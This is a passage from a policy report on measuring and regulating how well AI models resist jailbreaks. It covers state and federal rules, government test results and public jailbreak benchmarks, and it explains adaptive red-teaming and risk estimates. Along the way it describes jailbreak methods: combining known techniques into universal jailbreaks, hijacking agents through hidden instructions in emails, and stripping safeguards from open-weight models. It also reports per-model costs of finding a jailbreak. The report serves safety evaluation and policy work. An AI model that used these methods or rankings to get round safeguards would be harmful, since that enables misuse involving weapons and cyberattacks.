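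Illinois also requires something new: a yearly independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this duty, which starts in 2028, has no equivalent in California or New York. In the engrossed bill, auditors report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls. They get access to unredacted documents. But the bill doesn't require them to attack the model. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test in its framework without learning whether those tests were any good. (Who the auditors should be, and how much the public should see, is a separate dispute.)

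The bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would seem to cover an inflated robustness claim. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption could matter a great deal for jailbreak scores, because AI judges disagree so widely that a developer could publish a flattering score from one defensible judge without saying anything false.

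State law could become more specific without new legislation. California and Illinois both require developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body published a method for testing safeguards, developers would have to address it in their frameworks, though they could say they had chosen a different method.

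### A federal threshold for hacking ability

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed it, in consultation with other officials.

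The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order sets no waiting period before a public release.

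All of this concerns what a model can do. Section 3 doesn't test safeguards or mention jailbreaks, refusals or classifiers. Two models with equal hacking ability would qualify equally as covered models, even if only one refused malicious requests. The process also excludes biological and chemical weapons.

That fits the order's main purpose of helping defenders prepare. The order also aims to make covered models available, where appropriate, to government agencies and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These users need to know which models are good at finding weaknesses in software, and they may prefer looser safeguards for their own work. The order deals with misuse mostly after it happens, by making it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

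But without a test of safeguards, no one can judge from the designation whether a model is safe to sell. Because the benchmark is classified, most outside researchers can't check even the capability result.

Section 3 of the order also states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. A company whose model crosses the threshold can therefore decline to share it and still sell it. This restriction applies only to what Section 3 authorises. The order expressly preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws, including export control.

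In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and prohibit developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part. The tests would include red-teaming with jailbreaks that match those expected from sophisticated attackers. Unlike the executive order, the bill would make participation compulsory and have the government test safeguards. It will lapse if it hasn't become law by the time the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

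### What CAISI tests and publishes

The US government tests safeguards through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of laboratories it has agreements with to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the administration's earlier emphasis on rapid innovation without guardrails. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the administration's priorities.

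These are agreements, and CAISI has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. It may gain some influence through government purchasing. NIST lists a memorandum with the General Services Administration, the government's procurement agency, under which CAISI will help evaluate AI during procurement. A developer could in principle lose government business over a poor result without losing other sales.

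CAISI's public evaluations have concentrated on Chinese models, with American ones for comparison. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. Its first major report, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models. CAISI found that the most secure of them, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models.

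A gap that large is hard to explain by judge error or an unlucky choice of prompts. But the test used a known technique that the American models' developers may already have seen, so the 8% doesn't measure how those models would do against an attacker who adapted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made political use of the evaluation, which was not tied to any legal threshold, when he argued that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

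Later evaluations were uneven in what they covered:

| Model and date of publication | Safeguard results published |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Response to malicious requests under a common jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber and biology requests, with and without public jailbreaks, and refusals on hacking tasks |
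| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Whether safeguards prevented hacking tasks |

The evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered capabilities, censorship and adoption. The later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capabilities and cost, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved since the 94% result. A regulator could hardly base a rule on a measurement that its own testing body makes only some of the time.

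The most informative report is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model from a Beijing company. To test cyber safeguards, the testers used 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. They made each request first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. AI judges decided whether the answers complied fully. The testers also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained, because an answer can comply without being useful.

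GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, even with a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. On sensitive biology questions, it complied less often than the other Chinese models but more often than the American ones. The biology test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so some detailed answers may have been wrong.

Then the testers gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks in which it had to develop working attacks on known software flaws, acting as an agent over as many as 300 turns, and it never refused. The static set of 30 openly malicious requests and the practical hacking tasks gave nearly opposite impressions of the model's cyber safeguards. If a law had set a pass mark on the 30 requests, GLM-5.2 might well have passed while helping with all ten hacking tasks.

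The two results are compatible because the hacking tasks, unlike the requests in the first test, had no obvious bad purpose. Security professionals develop attacks for legitimate reasons, so a developer may decide that a model should help with such work. Whether those ten tasks count as safeguard failures is a policy judgement, much like the one Anthropic faced when it reviewed the candidate breaks of Fable 5.1.

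Thirty requests is also a small number. If a model refused all 30, and they were a random sample of malicious cyber requests, its true failure rate could be almost 10% at the usual 95% confidence level. The test can separate 94% from 8%, but a regulator couldn't use it to determine whether a well-defended model fails 1% of the time or 5%.

CAISI used an adaptive test for one other kind of attack, agent hijacking. The attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, hoping the agent will follow them. None of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for attacks tailored to each model, trying one candidate after another. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models, a difference that the public attacks alone would not have shown.

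A difference in safeguards also complicates the comparison between countries. The testers reached the American models through the developers' cloud services, with the same safeguards that the public gets, including classifiers. They ran the Chinese models on their own servers without adding safeguards. CAISI warns that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. So its figures for prompt-based jailbreaks are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse such a model. The figures are still useful to a company that wants to build a product on GLM-5.2 and needs to know what the model will refuse before adding its own safeguards.

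This also limits what a pass under China's standard could mean abroad. The Chinese rules cover services offered to the public, and a provider can add filters that don't come with the downloaded weights. A model could meet the standard in China with those filters and do badly without them on CAISI's servers, and both results could be correct.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. The 32-step exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models completed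 it in six or seven of ten attempts, though with some of their safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure their full ability.

The two institutes published these findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before its own deadline for releasing the weights. CAISI hasn't always published so quickly. An opinion article in Just Security, by someone who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. With an open-weight model, a delay like that makes a safeguard result too late to change the release, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

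## The case for shared benchmark scores as a regulatory standard

Developers usually describe a new model's safeguards by comparing them with those of their earlier models. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. FAR.AI argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that such a comparison shows whether a model has improved, but not whether it is secure by a common standard or how it compares with competitors' models. A government needs to know those last two things to hold every company to the same rule.

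Supporters of shared benchmarks want every developer to face the same requests, the same attacks and the same judge. A company could then learn its score before release, and a regulator could repeat the test afterwards and expect much the same result. The test would be cheap enough to rerun whenever a developer changed its safeguards. A developer could also appeal a bad score, because someone else could check the record of each prompt, answer and verdict. Anthropic's own ruling on the candidate jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 would be hard to check in this way.

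Publishing more benchmarks doesn't create a standard. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Developers reported results on a narrow and idiosyncratic selection, and nothing ensured that major models were tested on the same benchmarks.

The argument for a legal minimum also relies on the fact that failing a benchmark is more informative than passing it. When a model fails, the tester has a working attack to show the developer, whereas a pass shows only that those particular attacks didn't work. A benchmark can therefore be good at identifying badly defended models even if it can't certify that a model is well defended.

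### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons is a consortium of companies and academic researchers that grew out of a project to measure computing speed. Its jailbreak benchmark makes each harmful request first plainly and then with an attack around it, and the same judge scores both answers. The main result is the difference:

resilience gap = share of safe answers without attack − share of safe answers under attack

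In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 open-weight text systems for version 0.5 of the benchmark, using 1,200 requests that covered 12 kinds of harm. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07% under attack. Attacks lowered the grades of 35 systems, 29 by one grade and six by two.

The grades depend on how often a system gives unsafe answers compared with a reference system, which in version 0.5 was a small open-weight model with good general performance. The last column of this table assumes that the reference gives unsafe answers 10% of the time:

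| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers if the reference rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe, whatever the reference | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | Up to 5% |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate | Between 5% and 15% |
| Fair | At least one and a half times, but less than three times | 15% to just under 30% |
| Poor | Three times or more | 30% or more |

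The same bands apply with and without attack. A system that gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests and 20% of requests under attack would therefore drop from Good to Fair. No system in version 0.5 scored above Good under attack.

A relative scale is awkward for regulation. Goel and colleagues explain that a grade of Good or better reflects a competitive level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot at the time. A law that required a Good would make developers keep up with the reference system, and the legal standard would change whenever MLCommons picked a new one. This might be useful, since the standard could rise as safeguards improved. But a regulator could not tell from the grade how much harm a system with a Good could do. Goel and colleagues say the grades are not a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

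Version 1.0, from October 2026, names the systems it tested. Maple and colleagues chose eight popular open-weight models by a published procedure and used 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. They dropped the professional advice category, which had required only a disclaimer. They chose the attacks from a classification of known techniques, so readers can see which types the benchmark covers without learning the attacks.

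The judge also changed, and now scores separately whether an answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. For most kinds of harm, the top score on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer can therefore count as unsafe for endorsing a crime without explaining how to commit it. This matters to a regulator who cares mainly about practical help.

The share of unsafe answers rose 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack. The increase was largest in the categories where models gave the fewest unsafe answers without attack. It rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, and from 3.65% to 17.85% for weapons of mass destruction. The increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without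 it.

Maple and colleagues can't yet explain these negative gaps. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered requests. The judge may also have failed to understand some of the answers. The difference matters to a regulator because a model that fails to understand an attack today might understand it after an upgrade.

The overall gap fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0, but this doesn't show that models have become safer, because MLCommons changed the models, requests, attacks and judge between the two versions. Version 1.0 also tests only single text prompts and doesn't let the attacker adapt.

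Its judge is still a serious weakness. On human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, even a perfectly safe system would appear to give unsafe answers 37.9% of the time. The overall figure under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have done better on the benchmark than on the labelled answers, perhaps because the benchmark contained more flat refusals. That is reassuring, but it also means nobody can use the published error rates to correct the scores. For a perfectly safe system to earn the top grade, Excellent, the judge could wrongly flag no more than one answer in a thousand.

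Maple and colleagues accept that the percentages are imprecise, but argue that comparing each system with a reference system removes part of the error. This works only for errors that affect all systems equally, and they acknowledge that some may not. They also withhold each system's results for individual kinds of harm until they can publish margins of error with them. A regulator interested only in biological weapons would need those results.

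For now, the benchmark also leaves out the models that a frontier law would mainly cover. MLCommons tested no closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing and partly because a developer could keep the prompts sent to its servers. A law could override the terms of service, but the prompts would still need protection.

### FAR.AI's minimum floor

FAR.AI's benchmark does cover leading closed models, and it tests something narrower than MLCommons' does, namely whether someone using well-known techniques can find a reusable way past a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines a Minimal Standard under which no known or easily discoverable attack of this kind should reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

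A standard based on shared benchmark scores requires only that a developer use defences that competitors already run in their products. Regulators don't have to decide how much robustness would be enough, which would require a detailed study of the attackers and the possible harm. The standard also avoids much of the vagueness of a phrase like "sufficiently minimized". A company can hardly object that the standard is technically impossible when its rivals have met it.

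The testers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the testers sampled 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 by hand. None of the attacks was adaptive.

The test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of these five domains. To save money, the testers worked in three rounds. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 others, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called it a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set in one domain. A combination that worked on 70% of the requests would not qualify but would still be alarming.

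Here are the results for the four newest models, from July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000 |

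More than three quarters of the expert's 1,500 combinations worked on Grok 4.5. That is hard to blame on an unlucky choice of attacks. It was also avoidable, since all 1,500 failed on two other models and on the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

These failures are more convincing because the automated judge rarely counts a failed attack as a success. When checked against human labels on 600 answers, it made this mistake for only 2.3% of failed attacks. At that rate, an attack that never worked would get about two false successes out of 72, well below the 54 needed to count as a universal jailbreak.

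A pass is less reliable, because the judge missed 23.6% of the successful attacks. If it missed that share everywhere, an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to reach the 75% score that counts as universal. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67% on average and fall short. The errors can't be quite so uniform, since the testers recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Still, random search found no universal biology jailbreaks on the four newest models, and the judge's misses make that weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

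Timm and colleagues state that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". They left out classes of attack, including adaptive ones, and did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. In its launch statement, FAR.AI likewise calls the result for the two strongest models "not a certificate of safety". But FAR.AI overstates the attack's reach when it says that $58 was enough for one that worked across every domain. The $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

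### How the cost is calculated

The headline prices come from a simple division:

average cost = money spent on the random search ÷ universal jailbreaks found

At $58 each, the 63 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 would have cost about $3,700 in total. The 18 jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro would have cost about $5,000. These are small sums for a regulator, although they exclude the cost of building the tools and writing the requests.

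An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and can save money by dropping bad candidates early. Timm and colleagues therefore also give a more elaborate estimate, which is roughly:

expected cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The imagined attacker tries each candidate technique on eight requests and discards it unless it works on at least four. A candidate that passes gets 95 more attempts, for a total of 103, which is enough to distinguish reasonably well between a technique that works 85% of the time and one that works 75%. If one candidate in 20 passes, the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95, or about 13 attempts per candidate, almost 90% fewer than if every candidate got the full check. The full formula also raises the estimated effort when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find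 by chance than ten different ideas.

The two methods can give very different prices. For Grok 4.5 and cyberattacks, the simple average is $24 and the elaborate estimate is $206. Cyber was the model's cheapest domain by the first method, but the most expensive by the second, among the four domains in which the search found anything. The order of the models is much more stable. Under every setting the researchers chose, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, and the other two stayed above $12,000. A law could reasonably use that order, or the fact that a search found a universal jailbreak, but it shouldn't set a minimum price in dollars.

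The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. When 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, since 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The researchers convert this limit into a cost, which is the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. The number therefore reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and a longer unsuccessful search would raise it even if the model stayed the same. It also doesn't cover an attacker who uses other techniques.

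### Refusing everything, and leaked questions

A benchmark that also scores answers to harmless requests can stop developers from getting a high score with a model that refuses everything. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index, launched by the benchmarking company on 1 December 2026, that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones about the same kind of harm. The index uses four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attacks.

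The score gives more weight to refusals, so the exact formula matters. If the score were an ordinary average in which refusals counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67%, slightly more than one that refused half of the harmful requests and answered 95% of the harmless ones. A regulator could avoid this trade-off by setting separate limits for the two kinds of error, as China's standard does in its appendix.

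The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes a common standard easier to agree on, because companies don't first have to settle what a model should say about politics or privacy. But false refusals often do the most damage in dual-use work, such as defensive security or protein design, where people disagree about what a model should answer.

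A separate problem is that developers can train on leaked questions. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret, but version 1.0 of its benchmark took the underlying requests from a public practice set. It plans to use a private set in the next version. The security company Gray Swan already keeps its test items private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on chemical and biological misuse. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt at chemical misuse had a 5.7% chance of succeeding with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

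Governments can also offer a shared test without publishing the questions. In July 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which lets developers volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. Every participant gets the same data and metrics, and NIST (2026) says it will ensure that nobody uses the evaluation data for training. The programme doesn't test jailbreaks yet, as its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

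Keeping the questions secret makes appeals harder, because a developer can't easily challenge what it hasn't seen. MLCommons tries to solve this by keeping the full record of prompts, answers and scores for authorised auditors. It also gave the developers of the eight models 14 days' notice before publication. A developer facing a legal penalty would probably need more time, and a right to have someone independent examine the record.

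### What governments could do with the scores

FAR.AI proposes three uses for a shared minimum standard, none of which would ban a model from sale. Governments could require it for the AI systems they buy, use it to decide where to spend limited testing budgets, and refer to it when discussing common expectations with other countries.

Procurement is probably the easiest place to start, because a government can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating the whole market. CAISI already has an agreement to help the US government's procurement agency evaluate AI. Under a rule based on the July results, agencies could have bought Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developers of the excluded models would have had a strong reason to add the missing defences and a clear way to show they had done so.

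There is also some evidence that a cheap test can help experts decide where to look. For Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, random combinations succeeded most often in largely the same domains as the expert's combinations (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten pairs of model and domain). A regulator could run the random search on every model and then send its experts to the weakest areas. This helps least with the best-defended models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the random search found no universal jailbreak in either and so gives experts little idea of where to begin.

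MLCommons also intends its benchmark for use inside companies. Goel and colleagues suggest that a developer set a maximum resilience gap for each kind of harm and hold back any release that exceeds it. The test records would also serve as evidence in audits under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Limiting the gap alone would be a mistake, because a model that gave unsafe answers 40% of the time both with and without attacks would have a gap of zero. A better rule would limit the rate of unsafe answers under attack, on which MLCommons bases its resistance grade.

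The broadest argument for a minimum score is that attackers can choose among models. If one model refuses to help with a weapon, they can try another, so adding basic defences to the worst-defended model may do more good than further improving the best-defended one. Voluntary standards are weak because the companies that most need to improve can ignore them.

This argument is persuasive for closed models, but a minimum score does less for open-weight ones, whose users can remove the safeguards. FAR.AI, for example, used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to draft harmful requests and to produce sample answers for its scoring guides. An attacker refused by every closed model could try the same thing. This matters less the further open-weight models lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities.

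### When the floor becomes the target

One objection is that developers will aim for whatever the regulator measures. A company could train its model to recognise only the tested techniques. It might also move staff from open-ended red-teaming, which can produce embarrassing results, to work on a benchmark it knows how to pass. Buyers might then treat a passing score as proof of safety, despite FAR.AI's warnings.

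Supporters reply that a developer can't pass a good test simply by memorising it. FAR.AI kept some attacks private, and the published techniques can be combined in so many ways that blocking particular prompts wouldn't help much. A developer would have to defend against the techniques in general, which is the purpose of the floor. This is a good answer for known techniques, but it doesn't show that the same defences would stop a new technique. Whether fixed tests predict resistance to a determined attacker is an empirical question.

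Maple and colleagues expect some developers to train models to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside it is harmless. They think this could improve resilience with little loss of useful ability. It could also cause a score to overstate how well the model recognizes harm. In future, they may test refusals based on a prompt's resemblance to a jailbreak separately from refusals based on harm.

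Supporters also point out that a low minimum score is better than none. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would both have become safer if their developers had merely aimed for the minimum. That seems right for companies below it. The benefit is less clear for Anthropic and OpenAI, which were already above it, and a legal minimum could weaken the case for spending more. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring every company to meet the minimum and, separately, to test more deeply.

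Finally, FAR.AI promises to raise the standard as attacks and defences change. It can update a leaderboard at any time, but laws take longer to change. If a statute named version 1.0, that version would remain the legal requirement even after attackers had developed new methods. If the statute instead required the current version, FAR.AI, a private nonprofit, could change companies' legal duties by publishing an update. A government agency could review each new version before adopting it, though this would cause some delay.

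## The case for requiring adaptive testing

FAR.AI bases its jailbreak prices on an attacker who makes little effort, and says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that someone who can learn from what works would probably find far more ways past the safeguards. Security researchers argue that tests should use this more capable attacker. When a classifier blocks a request, a real attacker tries to work out why and changes the approach. A test with a fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to someone who tries those attacks and then stops.

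Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, discusses AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*. Zou argues that a good score on benchmarks such as HarmBench can give "a false sense of security" because the harmful behaviours are fixed in advance and the attacks don't adapt. Gray Swan runs adaptive competitions, so Zou has a commercial interest in this view, but Zou also led the work on AdvBench, which is itself a static set. The US government's CAISI similarly writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security evaluations must "constantly evolve and adapt" because real adversaries tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

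Developers can also train against a published test. David Slater, co-founder of the red-teaming company Armadin, says in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that the company's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with extra training and help from human experts. Those agents may really have become better at hacking, which is what the benchmarks measured. Training against a published test of safeguards is more worrying, because a developer can block the published attacks without fixing the underlying weakness.

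Researchers learned this lesson earlier from adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered slightly so that an AI system misclassifies them. Many proposed defences passed the tests their inventors ran. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven had the same flaw, which made standard attacks fail without making the system much harder to fool. Attacks designed around the flaw defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, even though the inventors had tried to test them adaptively. A law that merely required "adaptive testing" could therefore fail if the testers were unskilled or half-hearted.

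*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) provides newer evidence from language models, using 21 scenarios in which one AI model attacks another over as many as 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Repetition alone may explain some of that increase, since 15 independent tries turn a 1% chance of success into 14%. Three attacking models together also found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

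### The steps of an adaptive test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out a general process in February 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers:

1. state what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they have in mind
2. describe the safeguards they plan to use
3. gather evidence that the safeguards work, with help from third parties
4. plan regular reassessments
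5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

UK AISI accepts static tests as one kind of evidence, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. A developer could therefore follow the principles without relying mainly on adaptive tests.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which has several co-authors from UK AISI, gives a much more detailed procedure. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example covers a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. By late October 2026, the institute had listed no revision of either document on its blog, although that month it published its views on the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

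The tester starts by defining the attacker. Clymer and colleagues choose a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. Red team members should be better at jailbreaking than this novice and have at least the same access and resources. They can use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget, and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. If they can't jailbreak the model, a novice probably can't either. This test doesn't cover a well-funded group, so a developer worried about one would need a stronger team.

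The red team also has to want to succeed. An employee with shares in the company might not try hard to break the safeguards if that would delay a release. Clymer and colleagues would therefore hire contractors who own no shares, pay them a wage plus a bonus for breaking the safeguards, and drop any who do much worse than the rest. Members of the public could also take part, but would earn money only if they succeeded.

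Next, the tester has experts on the threat write a fixed set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Red-teamers can reword the requests, split them up and ask them in any order. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). The score measures how much of the model's ability a jailbreak recovers, which Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 left unclear.

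The rules for submitting answers can make a model look safer or more dangerous. A real attacker may not know whether an answer is right, and could lose weeks by acting on a wrong one. The most realistic test would hide the correct answers from the red-teamers and penalise wrong submissions heavily. Clymer and colleagues hide the answers but allow a new submission every five minutes, with no penalty for wrong ones. They also describe a test that is harder on the model, in which the red-teamers know the correct answers from the start. That would suit long-running tests, where the same people eventually see the same requests again. To compare developers, a regulator would have to make them all use the same rules.

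The red team should then attack the whole system that customers will use. In the example, this includes refusal training, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and updates every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Some of these are awkward to test together, because red-teamers who kept getting banned would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. Instead of banning them, the developer tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their totals. A separate team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks.

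The same model can have different safeguards in different products. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, therefore recommends that developers report on each major version they offer. A result for Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, is weak evidence about Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

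If the safeguards fail, the developer repairs them and tests again before release. The red team must be free to respond to the repair, because rerunning only the prompts that worked before would be a static test. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of a successful jailbreak and giving each one to a different red-teamer, to measure more reliably how well the developer's updates work. Apart from these repairs, the developer must not train on the red team's prompts, because the safeguards might then become good at stopping only those particular people.

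Testing continues after release, when far more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer must improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a forecast that the risk will exceed its limit. They simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak and found that the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a one-month deadline was short enough. But they chose that deadline arbitrarily, and the three-month result depends on the simulation's inputs. If a jailbreak let someone cause mass harm within days, a month would be far too long.

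### Turning hours into risk

This kind of test gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they fulfilled after a given time. To judge whether the delay is long enough, Clymer and colleagues estimate the harm per year:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected harm from a successful attempt. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded model on the market and subtracts the risk with no model.

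Safeguards lower the risk by making attackers spend more time for the same chance of success. Suppose an attacker needs 20 days to make 200 useful requests to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. The attacker now needs 60 days to have the same chance of success as after 20 days without safeguards. If 50 of every 100 attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10 would persist for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that chance of success by 80%.

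A rule based on how much effort a jailbreak takes can work even though skilled attackers usually succeed in adaptive tests. UK AISI has jailbroken every system it tested, so a law that allowed no jailbreaks would have kept all of those models off the market. But Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and a regulator would want a test that could measure such an improvement.

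Seven hours may not be enough, because it is only a minor delay to someone prepared to spend more than two weeks. A novice might need much longer than UK AISI's expert testers, or might find a working jailbreak online in minutes. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep searching the internet for jailbreaks after release.

Their formula looks more precise than it is, because experts have to guess how many people will attempt an attack and how long each will persist. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and warn that very cautious guesses could burden companies with false alarms. The method works worst when a few answers are enough to do serious harm, because the developer has no long series of requests to interrupt.

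Even so, the calculation lets others see and challenge the guesses behind it. A regulator can at least tell whether the developer expects ten attackers or ten thousand.

### What it costs

Expert testing costs more than running a benchmark, but the known costs are small for a frontier company. At an assumed rate of $300 an hour, Trajectory Labs' 74 hours of work on Fable 5.1 would cost about $22,000.

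Public competitions are cheap for the number of attempts they attract. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest with UK AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. They succeeded 62,000 times and shared $171,800 in prizes, or about $7,800 per model, excluding staff and computing costs.

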